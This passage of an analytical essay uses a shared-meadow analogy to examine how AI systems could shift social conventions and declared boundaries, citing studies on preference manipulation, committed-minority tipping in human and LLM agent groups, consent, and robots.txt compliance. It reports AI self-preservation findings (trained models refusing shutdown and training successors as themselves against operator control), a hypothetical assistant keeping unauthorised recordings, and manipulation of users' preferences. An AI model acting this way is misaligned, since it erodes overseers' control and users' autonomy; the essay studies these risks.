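In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this at first and score it at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would score seeing more of them at +100. What the system does depends on whether it uses Bob's original scores or his later ones.

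| Whose judgement counts | What the best-scoring system does |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Converts him, if it has more than two steps |
| Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even if it has only one step |
| Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Every Bob there could be | Nothing |

Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change someone's preferences if doing so would raise the long-run average reward. Something similar happens in the meadow if the district fines the western neighbour one strip's worth of grass each time her cattle take half a strip. She loses half a strip's worth overall that summer, but the line moves permanently by 0.05 of a strip, and after ten more summers the extra grazing has made up the loss.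 If she plans only five summers ahead, she has no reason to cross.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans does not reliably prevent manipulation, however. Clickbait attracts readers immediately but erodes their trust in the website later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives gradually become its users' wishes. A system could manipulate a convention in the same way, but it would have to change what people expect of one another as well as what each of them wants.

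### A stubborn quarter

One way to manipulate a convention is to have enough people behave as if a new one were already in force. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many people this takes. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both members of a pair the same face. Each then typed a name for it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group did, yet every group soon settled on one name.

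The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the group, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new one by the last round. In the other five, where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the ordinary participants switched. The largest minority that failed to change the name was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

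In the model the researchers used, a quarter of the group can outweigh the other three quarters because people remember only their last dozen or so partners and choose the name that would have worked best with them. Suppose someone remembers exactly twelve partners, and no one has converted yet. The chance that confederates made up most of those twelve is about 1 in 1,500 if they are 15% of the group, and about 1 in 70 if they are 25%. Each person who switches, even briefly, becomes another partner using the new name, which makes the next switch more likely. Below the tipping point, these converts switch back before they can win over others.

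Centola and colleagues do not consider the 25% threshold universal. Their model predicts a higher threshold, though still well below half, when people have longer memories, and only a slightly higher one when people are biased towards the existing convention. They also note that governments and organisations can pay people to pose as ordinary members of online communities, and cite research on China's "50 Cent Party", whose members post on social media to steer conversation away from grievances.

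The participants in the experiment had no stake in what anyone called a face. In the meadow, the eastern neighbour loses land if the line moves, so he has a reason to resist. The threshold for changing a property convention could therefore be much higher than a quarter. But most of the district has no stake in his strip, and he can't get help defending it unless they agree with him about where the line runs.

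### Language models that give way to one

If AI agents come to do much of the buying, sharing and negotiating that boundaries govern, their conventions will matter too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar naming game with populations of language-model agents. Agents played in pairs, each choosing a letter, and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. They could see their last few interactions, but the researchers did not tell them that they belonged to a population. Populations of all four models tested settled on shared letters.

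They then added agents committed to a rival letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a population that initially agreed on the weaker of two letters switched to the stronger one even without committed agents.

Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed which letter was weaker, because the bias appeared only once they had some history. On their first move, Llama-3.1 agents chose Q and M about equally often. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many interactions, this asymmetry pulled whole populations towards M.

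All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact thresholds are weak evidence about today's systems. The spread between them matters more, because a designer who knew that human groups tip at around a quarter could not assume the same of AI agents, or that a new model would behave like the last one. Committed agents are also easy to produce. Persuading a quarter of a district to insist on a new line takes years of organising, while someone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of an agent that always insists on it. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could use tipping points to impose their own norms.

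Any two agents could meet in their populations, whereas real agents deal mostly with a few regular partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight different networks where each agent had three neighbours, and varied how many past interactions the agents could see. They studied how conventions form and did not add committed minorities. Across 432 runs, more rival conventions survived when agents had longer memories or when the network was made up of tight clusters. Agents in the clustered networks matched their partners about nine times in ten, even though the population as a whole had several conventions.

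An agent inside one of these clusters would have every reason to think that its cluster's convention was the only one. Someone who wanted to change the boundary might need to win over only one cluster, though nobody has yet tested that. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that a rule based on partners' recent behaviour fitted the agents' choices better than one based on each agent's own past rewards. If that holds more widely, someone could steer agents just by controlling what they see of one another's behaviour.

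### Taking first and waiting

A committed minority has to persuade others to act differently, but someone who takes a thing and holds on to it only needs them to do nothing. In international politics this is called a fait accompli, and the political scientist Dan Altman has collected data on how states use it to gain territory.

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) finds that attempts to conquer whole countries nearly ended after 1945, but that attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. States bent on conquest now more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war, whereas before 1945 they often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman concludes that the risk of war restrains states much more than the norm against changing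 borders by force, which many scholars had credited with nearly ending conquest.

Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. As the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises it, the fait accompli has become the main form of conquest, and many wars since 1945 began when a state misjudged what its victim would tolerate. The tactic is therefore risky, because states often do fight back. But the pattern is what we would expect from the drifting line. States that want more land take pieces too small to be worth a fight, so the norm does little to stop them.

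Seizing land does not by itself change a convention. A state can hold a province for decades while its neighbours still mark the old border on their maps. The seizure becomes accepted possession when people begin to plan around it, as they do under Hume's rule of prescription once the original title is too old to trace. Families build houses on the land, banks lend against them, and children grow up there. Critch defines stealing partly as upsetting expectations about who controls what, and by this point taking the land back would upset more of those expectations than leaving it alone.

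An AI system could do something similar with information. Suppose a household assistant starts keeping recordings that nobody clearly allowed it to keep, and the family comes to rely on them to find lost keys and settle arguments about who said what. When someone finally objects, deleting the recordings would deprive the whole family of something they use. The assistant's makers could then point to the family's reliance as evidence that recording had become normal in that house.

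### Exceptions that invite more exceptions

A third way to manipulate a convention is through a series of reasonable requests, without any intrusion. The neighbours' rule might be that no cattle cross the line. The western neighbour asks for an exception in droughts, which seems humane, and later for one during calving. The eastern neighbour then asks for an exception for his goats.

In *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* (November 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen explains why this tends to escalate. When a rule has exceptions, people think they might win one too, especially if the existing ones favour a particular group. People therefore find a simple rule easier to agree on, even if it is nobody's favourite. A simple rule is also easier to enforce. Before you punish someone for breaking a rule, you want to be confident that others will see it as a breach and will see your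 punishment as fair. Even a slightly more complicated rule makes it harder to tell when others will think it applies, and harder still to tell when they will think that you think so.

Benson-Tilsen offers this as a conjecture and would like to see it modelled. A rough calculation supports it. Suppose two neighbours read any single clause of a rule the same way 19 times out of 20, and their misreadings are independent. They will agree on a one-clause rule 95% of the time, but on every clause of a ten-clause rule only about 60% of the time. The longer rule gives someone who wants to cross the boundary far more disagreements to use as an excuse. Benson-Tilsen makes the same point about people who are nearly always nice and have a good explanation for each lapse. The explanations may be true, but an exploiter could give the same ones.

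A rule is simple in this sense if everyone knows what everyone means by it, even if the rule is long. People can therefore make a complicated rule simpler by spreading the knowledge it depends on. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of the fear that allowing abortion at any stage puts a society on a slippery slope. If everybody knew when neurons first form in an embryo, and knew that everybody else knew it, they could agree to stop there. Benson-Tilsen compares such a stopping place to a terrace on a hillside. The stream in the meadow could be another stopping place, because neighbours who gave up the fifth strip as their line could still agree to hold at the stream after the sixth.

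A persuasive AI system would be well placed to ask for exceptions to a convention. It could present the most sympathetic case for each exception to thousands of people separately, without ever breaking the rule as it stood at the time. Each person might agree for good reasons, yet they could all end up understanding the rule differently.

### Freezing the line

The most direct defence is for designers to freeze the convention as it stood on a certain date and have the system respect that version from then on. If they froze the meadow's line after the fifth strip, crossing into the sixth would still be a trespass in the twentieth summer, so the western neighbour's system could not gain land by wearing down people's expectations.

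The most serious drawback of freezing a convention is that people can no longer correct its injustices. If designers had frozen the nine–one split, a system would still keep the poorer neighbour's cattle off the ninth strip after the whole district had agreed to equal halves. If they had frozen Australian property law in 1981, the year before Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people went to court, the system would still deny that the islanders held any title to their gardens.

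Carroll and colleagues show that a system with a frozen standard may try to reverse changes in a person's preferences. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and he later recovers, the best policy by the frozen standard is to convert him back. They call this "reward lock-in". Updating the standard from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one. A frozen standard can also lead a system to make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that kept his original ambition as its standard would push him into poetry and keep him there.

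Somebody also has to pick the date for freezing the convention, and anyone who learned of it in advance would have a reason to shift the boundary before then. A frozen convention would not cover anything invented later. For example, customs from 1990 don't cover who may copy a person's voice with a computer.

A more flexible version would let the line move as it would have moved if the system had never existed. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar standard and object that it gives up any improvement the system might have helped people make. The standard also requires knowing what would have happened without the system. That might be possible for one robot in one meadow, if a similar meadow down the road has no robot. It would be much harder once AI systems took part in most of the district's dealings, because no unaffected district would be left for comparison.

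### Counting only willing change

Designers could instead let the convention change but count a change only if the people it affects accept it without pressure. The eastern neighbour's silence about the half strip would not count, because he kept quiet to avoid a fight.

Taken strictly, this gives everyone a veto. In the nine–one meadow, the western neighbour would lose four strips by moving to equal halves, so she can refuse, and nobody may press her. The standard in the last row of the table has the same weakness, since it requires every possible version of a person to find the system's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such a standard would often recommend doing nothing in practice. They regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and want to limit its extent and kind.

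One of Kanwal and Tran's limits is that people should endorse the outcome when they look back on it. This would allow changes that people resist at first and are later glad of. But the endorsement comes from the person as they are at the end, and a system that has had years to work on them may have produced that endorsement as well as the change. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine this limit with others, including one on how far the system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. They apply their limits to the whole course of an interaction. In the meadow, a cap of half a strip in total would stop the drift, while a cap of half a strip a summer would let it continue indefinitely. However, a total has to be measured from some starting point, which brings back part of the problem of freezing.

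A rule that discounts changes won by pressure would also discount many of the changes that ended unjust conventions. The students at the whites-only lunch counters were putting pressure on the owners, and under such a rule the counters would have stayed segregated. We could separate legitimate pressure from illegitimate pressure, but we would then have to make a moral judgement about each case. We also have to say whose acceptance counts, and a community that confers personhood selectively could leave out the people the change would help.

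### Keeping the rule simple

It is easy to see when someone breaks a simple rule. If nothing may cross the fence after the fifth strip, then crossing it by half a strip is an obvious breach, and the eastern neighbour can count on the district to agree. He is therefore more likely to protest, and a crossing does not move the line if people protest against it.

The drawback is that simple rules fit individual cases badly. A ban on crossing the fence also forbids a neighbour from climbing over to pull a calf out of a ditch, and Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that a simple rule bundles many decisions in a combination few people would have chosen. Simplicity also doesn't protect a convention from a committed minority. In both naming experiments, the convention was a single name, which is as simple as a convention can be, and committed minorities overturned it. A simple rule can also be unfair, like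 the rule that runaways go back to the plantation, which was clear to everyone in Georgia.

### Taking away the gain

Each of these defences tries to control how the convention changes. Designers could instead leave the convention to people and make sure that the AI system does not benefit when the convention changes. A system acting for one of the neighbours would use a strip only if both the original line and the current line gave it to that neighbour. If the western neighbour's system shifted the line from the fifth strip to the sixth, it would still have to stop at the fifth. It would therefore gain nothing from committed copies of itself, small seizures or clever exceptions.

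This would also let people correct part of an old injustice. Suppose the original line gave her nine strips and him one, and the district later agrees on equal halves. Her system would withdraw to five strips, but his could still use only the one he had under the original line. Neither system would touch the four strips in between. His family would have to work those strips without his system's help, unless she told it that the land was no longer hers.

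## Boundaries set by an agent's own declaration

Declared boundaries are appealing because an agent can move one just by speaking, without waiting for the district's customs to change. The western neighbour does this if she tells a system that four of her strips are no longer hers. But someone who makes a statement about a boundary may be doing any of three things, one of which needs much more justification than the other two.

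She may be telling her neighbour about a boundary that already exists. Her water pipe under the fifth strip was hers before she mentioned it, but once she has told him it's there, he can't plead ignorance if he digs through it. She may be granting a waiver, which lets others do something they otherwise couldn't, as when she allows his goats to graze the fifth strip until October. Or she may be attempting an extension, which forbids something others would otherwise be free to do. If she announces that nobody may whistle within earshot of her cattle, he can reasonably ask what gives her the authority to forbid it.

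When someone declares a boundary, it isn't always obvious whether they are reporting where it already lies or extending it. Suppose a new colleague says that she doesn't shake hands. If the boundary around her body lies wherever she feels it to lie, she is reporting it, and anyone who shook her hand yesterday crossed it without knowing. If custom sets the boundary and allows handshakes, she is extending it, and yesterday's handshake was fine. Her colleagues will probably stop offering their hands in either case. But the difference affects what an AI system should do before she says anything. On the first view, it ought to find out where her boundary lies before it acts, while on the second it can rely on custom until she speaks up.

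### Permission for the surgeon

In the exchange about his safety plan, davidad used the example of a patient who wants a surgeon to cut out a tumour. The blade crosses the patient's skin, so an overzealous boundary protector would stop the operation, and the patient could do nothing about it. Critch hoped to solve this with "boundary protocols", which would specify how an agent opens its own boundary. davidad thought such protocols would be better than a plain ban on crossing, but did not see how to work out the mathematics.

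Many acts change what people owe one another, whether or not they are done for that purpose. If I knock over your vase, I owe you a new one, though I didn't break it in order to owe you anything. In the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory, someone exercises a normative power when their act changes people's duties, and the reason it changes them is that it is valuable for that person to be able to make the change at will. The patient exercises this power by consenting, which releases the surgeon from a duty not to cut because people are better off controlling who may cut them.

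On this account, an accurate prediction is no substitute for consent. Even if a system predicts with 99% confidence that a patient would agree to an operation, she hasn't waived her protection against it, because she hasn't used her power to do so. If she is unconscious and bleeding, the emergency justifies operating without her consent. The account also limits the power to waive protections to cases where it is valuable for people to have that control. A patient can waive the protection of his own body but not another patient's, and in many legal systems people cannot waive their freedom by selling themselves into slavery.

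A waiver also has a scope. Suppose a patient agrees to have her appendix out, and the surgeon notices a harmless cyst and removes that too. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), Tom Dougherty argues that people consent through behaviour that expresses their will about what someone else may do, and that the scope of their consent depends on the evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. The surgeon would not overstep by acting against a reservation the patient kept to herself, but he can't stretch her words to cover whatever he finds. If Dougherty is right, declarations can't replace convention altogether. A software assistant told to clear out an inbox has to know what people usually mean by that to tell whether it may delete tax records.

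People also change their minds. In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, its compiler, Chris Lakin, suggests that someone who makes a promise gives the other person a piece of themselves, so revoking it on terms they hadn't agreed to is theft. This could explain why it would be wrong for an AI system that had taken over the economy to promise to keep people fed and then stop. But a patient who backs out in the corridor isn't stealing from the surgeon, because she gave permission without making a promise. The neighbours' case lies between these. If the western neighbour said her waiver would last until October but withdraws it in July, after her neighbour has relied on it to let his own grass grow for hay, he has a grievance that the surgeon lacks. A system that kept a record of waivers would also need to record which ones people could withdraw, and with how much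 notice.

### Turning words into constraints

A formal checker can enforce a declared boundary only if someone translates the declaration into mathematics. In davidad's Open Agency Architecture, language models called "elicitors" would help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. According to an explanation of the plan quoted in the compilation, davidad would represent most of these wishes in terms of violations of Markov blankets, usually as prohibitions.

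Suppose the eastern neighbour tells an elicitor, "Keep her cattle off my land." The elicitor might write this as a constraint that no animal belonging to her is ever inside a region with certain coordinates. The checker could then test any plan against it. But the constraint would allow her to drain a foul pond onto his grass, which he would mind far more than a cow, and would forbid her from leading a lost calf home across his corner. A good elicitor would describe both cases to him and ask what he meant, which he might not have known until then.

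But he probably can't read the formula, so he has to trust the elicitor's explanation of it. An elicitor that chooses the examples also has some influence over his answers, and if it has preferences, it could lead him towards a boundary that suits it. Two elicitors from different developers could work separately and compare their formulas, though this would not catch a mistake they both made.

### Drawing a boundary around someone else

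Waivers are easier to accept than extensions because the speaker gives something up instead of taking something from other people who haven't agreed to it. Lakin raised the problem with extensions in an online discussion in 2023, after a commenter pointed out that some people back their personal boundaries with threats, even a threat to shoot anyone who repeats a certain remark. If a theory of boundaries allowed this, Lakin replied, I could "draw my boundary" to include you, and then shoot people I disliked for trying to talk to you.

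Lakin therefore separates boundaries from preferences. Any observer can find a boundary, which Lakin prefers to call a membrane, while preferences about how to deal with other people are up to each person. Someone who says "I only talk to people who don't yell at me" has a preference. She can act on it by leaving the room without anyone's permission, and the person yelling has no duty to stop. By contrast, a rule that "nobody may yell in this town" would have to bind people who never agreed to it.

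Self-declared boundaries work well for conversations and badly for much else. Suppose a woman tells a friend about her illness and asks him not to pass it on. Under a theory that draws boundaries only at membranes, the information is on his side once it is in his head, and her request is just a preference about his speech, which he could ignore without crossing anything. Most people would say that he had betrayed her if he did. Noise causes the opposite difficulty for a membrane theory. Sound from next door crosses the wall of a house at noon as well as at midnight, and the theory gives no reason to treat midnight differently. A field far from its owner's house has no membrane connecting it to her.

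Lakin's way of recognising an independent agent is also risky. Lakin knows that other people are sovereign because Lakin can't control them the way anyone can control a rock. By that test, a patient loses her sovereignty under anaesthetic, and everyone would lose theirs to an AI system that could predict and steer them well enough, which is when they would most need a boundary. Lakin has acknowledged something close to this, telling davidad that if you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, the person would no longer be sovereign from your perspective and the abstraction would fail.

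The objection survives these difficulties, since I can't acquire authority over you by announcing it. But it doesn't rule out every declaration that extends a boundary beyond custom. The colleague who refuses handshakes forbids something that custom allows, and few people would call it a power grab, since the hand is hers. A homeowner can likewise forbid shoes indoors. In both cases the speaker already has authority over the thing, and the declaration only exercises it. A declaration that tries to create authority, over another person or an unclaimed strip of meadow, needs a separate justification, and Locke and Kant disagreed about whether one party could provide it alone.

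### The tenth person

Duncan Sabien's *Benign Boundary Violations* (2022) compares declared and conventional lines in everyday life. People use "boundary" to mean either the line a person would draw between what is okay and what isn't, if they knew their own feelings perfectly, or the line society draws. Sabien guesses from experience that any given subculture sets the social line so that about 90% of the people present will not have their own lines crossed. Sabien expects the figure to vary, with more caution in matters that feel dangerous.

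In an office of forty people, a rule set at that level gives four of them too little protection. Their colleagues cross their boundaries all day while behaving normally, and when the four complain, people tell them they are overreacting. The other thirty-six get more protection than they need, some of them far more. Sabien is one of these, and enjoys being pushed into swimming pools, being insulted by friends, and having a housemate borrow $20 from a drawer to pay for pizza. Sabien calls such acts benign boundary violations because they cross society's line but not the recipient's own, and only the recipient can say whether an act was benign.

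If everyone declared their own line, the four could extend the office's rule and people like Sabien could waive it, so both groups would be better off. But someone has to find out what each person wants. If each of the forty workers asked all the others about a single kind of touch, they would ask 1,560 questions. If each wrote an answer on a shared list instead, forty statements would be enough, although a list can't easily record that someone welcomes hugs from only three close friends, or that she would rather not have one today.

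Sabien's main complaint is that asking spoils some of what it protects. A friend who sees that you are upset and hugs you shows that they know you. If they stop halfway to ask, you have to put an answer together in the middle of a crisis, and the hug feels less like a gift because you had to decide on it. Asking also disadvantages people who have trouble expressing themselves, especially under stress. Sabien doesn't rule out asking, but says people should weigh these drawbacks. Less is lost when a household robot asks, because few people want a robot to show affection by guessing what they need.

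Sabien describes the conventional line as a hint about what other people will help you enforce, which is another advantage it has over a list of declarations. If a colleague puts a hand on your arm and you knock it away, you can expect some support because everyone knows the rule against touching coworkers, although Sabien adds that victims of harassment often don't get that support. The worker with an unusual boundary can count on support only if the office also has a convention of respecting what people declare.

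### Declarations that people don't mean

Sabien relies on self-reports that are "non-pressured and endorsed across time". A waiver signed at gunpoint permits nothing. On Raz's account, this is because the power to waive exists to give people control, and it can't do that if someone else can force them to use it. Pressure without a threat is harder to judge. A tenant may let her landlord install a camera in the kitchen because she has nowhere else to live, and the poorer neighbour in a meadow split nine strips to one may declare that one strip is plenty.

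Other declarations are sincere but mistaken. A patient may agree to an operation that he wrongly thinks will take an afternoon and leave no scar. A person may not know where her own line is until someone crosses it, and Sabien notes that the grey area between okay and not okay can be wide. Asking again on another day, in different words, would catch some of these mistakes, but a patient with appendicitis can't wait a month to see whether he still wants the operation.

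Repeated checking doesn't help when people have learned to expect very little. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, carried out the year after the great Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen attributed the difference to low expectations rather than better health. Widows in that society had so little, and so little prospect of more, that many did not regard their condition as something to complain about. A survey team that returned every year might have got the same answer each time, even though no one pressed the widows to give it.

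A protector that accepted such people's declarations would protect very little for them, but overruling them would be the kind of interference a boundary constraint is supposed to prevent. One solution is to let a declaration settle what others may do, but treat it as weak evidence of how the speaker is faring. The system could offer a widow a doctor without sending one against her wishes. It could tell the poorer neighbour that families in the next district have five strips each, and let him decide whether one is still plenty.

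Designers might also ask for more evidence before accepting permission than before accepting a refusal. A mistaken refusal usually does less harm, because the person can generally still agree later. This reasoning fails in emergencies: for example, if relatives have pressured a patient into refusing a blood transfusion, a system that accepts every refusal immediately may follow their wishes and let her die.

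### What a language model counts as itself

AI systems might make declarations too, but it is less clear what those declarations would be about. If a developer deletes one copy of a model's trained parameters, does that destroy the model, remove part of it or leave it unaffected? In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether training could settle a model's answer, and what else would change if it did.

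They took five openly available models and made five versions of each. They trained every version on 1,200 short dialogues that described "I" as the model's weights, goal or preferences, the single process now running, or the whole family of related models. The dialogues stated when this self would end but expressed no wish to keep it going, and a separate model checked all of them for unintended preferences. They then tested each version in scenarios such as a maintainer proposing to end one of these five things and leave the others alone.

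| What "I" means | Change in refusals to end it (percentage points) | Calls an identical copy "me" | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | – | under 1% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 53% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 24% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 45% |

The models became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with, but mostly not of anything else. In 14 of the 20 cases where a model faced losing something it did not identify with, it objected less than before. A model that identified with its weights would usually accept being shut down if an identical copy took over, but not if an unrelated model did. When allowed to configure a successor, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train it as their own continuation 43% to 48% of the time, even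 though the operator was supposed to be in charge. Untrained models did so 4% of the time.

Hao and Ho collected multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations and did not test whether the models would act on them. The results still complicate proposals to let AI systems declare their own boundaries, because whoever writes 1,200 dialogues can decide what a model will ask others to protect. None of the five options in the table was harmless, either. The version that identified with a single running process was the least inclined to copy itself, but it objected most to being switched off.

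The goal definition, one of the five, comes close to Lakin's nightmare. Under it, any system pursuing the same objective is the model. If a person counts as a system, a model with the goal of curing malaria could sincerely include every malaria researcher in itself. Hao and Ho asked only about other deployments, so nobody knows whether their models would include people in themselves.

Prompts can change what models say about themselves without any retraining. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji told some models their true identity and told others that they were a rival model. The models' favouritism followed the identity they had been given, even when it was false. In *STEMMA* (2026), models given adversarial prompts wrongly claimed to come from other companies, most often Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both experiments concern the name a model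 gives itself, and a model could be wrong about its maker but still be consistent about whether its copies are part of it.

Reports of discomfort are similarly unstable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models a tool whose description implied that using it would bring relief. The models then reported that their task was less unpleasant, though the task had not changed. An AI system's declaration may express something real, but the surrounding wording can affect it enough that a single statement is poor evidence. A sensible minimum would be Sabien's two conditions plus a third, that the system gives the same account under different prompts.

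### A request at the door

The largest practical test of declared boundaries is a text file called robots.txt. Website owners have used it since 1994 to list the parts of a site that crawlers (automated visitors) should stay out of. An owner can address all crawlers or name particular ones, such as GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. Martijn Koster, who devised the system, and three co-authors made it a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. RFC 9309 states that the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and warns owners not to use the file in place of real security, partly because listing private pages there reveals their location.

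Under the standard, a crawler may fetch a page if no rule covers it or if the site has no such file. According to Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), 12.7% of leading sites ban AI crawlers by name and 1.8% explicitly welcome them. Another 27.2% ban all crawlers, whether or not the owner had AI in mind. The remaining 58.3% have either no file or one that states no position on AI. A crawler operator who wanted to respect all these owners' wishes would have to guess most of them.

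*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger replacement for robots.txt, reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers went from almost none to covering more than 5% of the text in large web collections used for training. For the most actively maintained sites, the figure was over a quarter. The proposal describes robots.txt as a signal of preference that people are trying to use as a licensing system.

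### How often crawlers comply

TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells content licensing, has published the most widely quoted measurements. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, a fourfold rise. Digiday reported that by the fourth quarter, 30% of the pages AI bots scraped were disallowed. The newest figures cover European sites in the first half of 2026. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that about 15% of the identified bots that fetch pages for AI assistants reached disallowed pages.

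The latest figure does not show that compliance improved in 2026, because it covers one kind of bot in one region, while the earlier figures are shares of visits by all kinds of AI bot. TollBit also has a commercial interest in showing that a polite request is not enough. A low count of violations may only show that few site owners have heard of a bot, since it can't violate a ban they haven't written. Only 9% of European sites ban Anthropic's page fetcher by name, compared with 26% in North America.

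In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), researchers compared how bots responded to increasingly strict rules, from a request to visit more slowly up to a ban on the whole site. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, which suggests that crawlers follow a declaration most readily when they lose little by doing so. Crawlers that serve search-engine marketing complied most, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers, which surprised the researchers given the press reports. Compliance varied a great deal between individual bots.

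Some of the violations come from a disagreement about whose wishes count. When someone asks a chatbot about a web page, the chatbot may fetch that page. OpenAI and Perplexity hold that robots.txt may not apply to such visits, because a person asked for them, and Google states in its documentation that its fetchers for such visits generally ignore the file. Anthropic tells site owners that all three of its bots obey it. An owner who wrote "no bots" in 2015 was hardly thinking of these visits, so the scope of the declaration is as uncertain as the scope of the patient's consent to the removal of a cyst.

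Site owners are also under pressure to allow crawlers. A site that bans OpenAI's search crawler no longer appears in ChatGPT's search answers, except as a simple link. PPC Land also cites research from Rutgers and Wharton finding that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A robots.txt file that allows crawlers therefore doesn't show whether the owner welcomes them or allows them only because blocking them would do the site too much harm.

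### Standards, courts and fences

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in January 2025 to give owners a more precise vocabulary. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the group expected to finish that September, but its chairs did not anticipate the response to its final call for comments. They told IETF members that the call had failed and asked to move the target to August 2026. By March 2026, according to IETF minutes, the group had removed many of the contentious terms.

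The group missed the new date as well, and has now spent almost two years on the informing part of the problem alone. The September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus. It would let owners allow or disallow three uses: training a generative model, feeding a page to one as input, and search. If an owner states no preference, it would count as "unknown", unlike under robots.txt, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a crawler should then assume. They also warn that a crawler often can't tell who made a declaration, and let whoever receives it decide whether to comply.

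In December 2025 an American court dismissed a claim that ignoring robots.txt violates the section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against circumventing technical controls on access. The publisher Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of scraping its sites despite their robots.txt files. In *Opinion & Order*, Judge Stein (2025) compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn, and added that ignoring a sign is not the same as breaking through a barrier. Three days later he refused to let Ziff Davis amend the claim, because even by the publisher's own account the file had no effect unless a bot's maker chose to heed it.

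The ruling concerns only one section of one statute, and the motion did not cover Ziff Davis's main claims of copyright infringement. A company that ignores robots.txt may still be liable for infringement when it copies a site's content. Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, concludes that American law has not yet settled that question.

A legislature can give such a declaration legal force, as the EU's 2019 copyright directive does. Under the directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For material online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. The reservation extends the rights holder's boundary by forbidding copying that would otherwise be allowed. It binds strangers because the law gives rights holders this power, which covers only works they already hold rights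 to.

Site owners who don't want to rely on courts or voluntary compliance can block crawlers outright. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, announced that from 15 September 2026 it would by default block training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertisements on new customers' sites. Owners can change this setting, but if they don't, Cloudflare will have set the boundary for them.

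## Whether one party's claim can bind everyone else

A website that blocks a crawler keeps it out, whatever the crawler's operator thinks of the owner's rights. A declaration, unlike a barrier, is supposed to give other people a duty to stay out even when nothing stops them from coming in.

In *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau traced civil society to the first man who enclosed a piece of ground, said "This is mine", and "found people simple enough to believe him". He thought anyone who had pulled up the stakes and warned the others not to listen would have spared humanity many wars and murders, because the fruits of the earth belong to everyone and the earth itself to nobody.

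The encloser was trying to extend his claim to land where anyone could have walked or gathered food before he spoke. If the others had laughed at him, his stakes and his words would not have made the land his. He got the land because they believed him, but that doesn't show they were right to believe him. Rousseau also thought that a warning would have come too late by then, because the idea of property had grown slowly out of many earlier ones. If so, the listeners were not entirely simple, since they already understood what it would mean for someone to own land.

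### A seat in the theatre

More than a century earlier, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had told a kinder version of the story. *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on the law of war, starts from the premise that God gave the earth to humanity in common. People could take what they needed, and it was unjust to take it from them. Grotius borrows Cicero's comparison to a theatre, where the seats are common property but each spectator can claim the one they are sitting in for as long as they stay.

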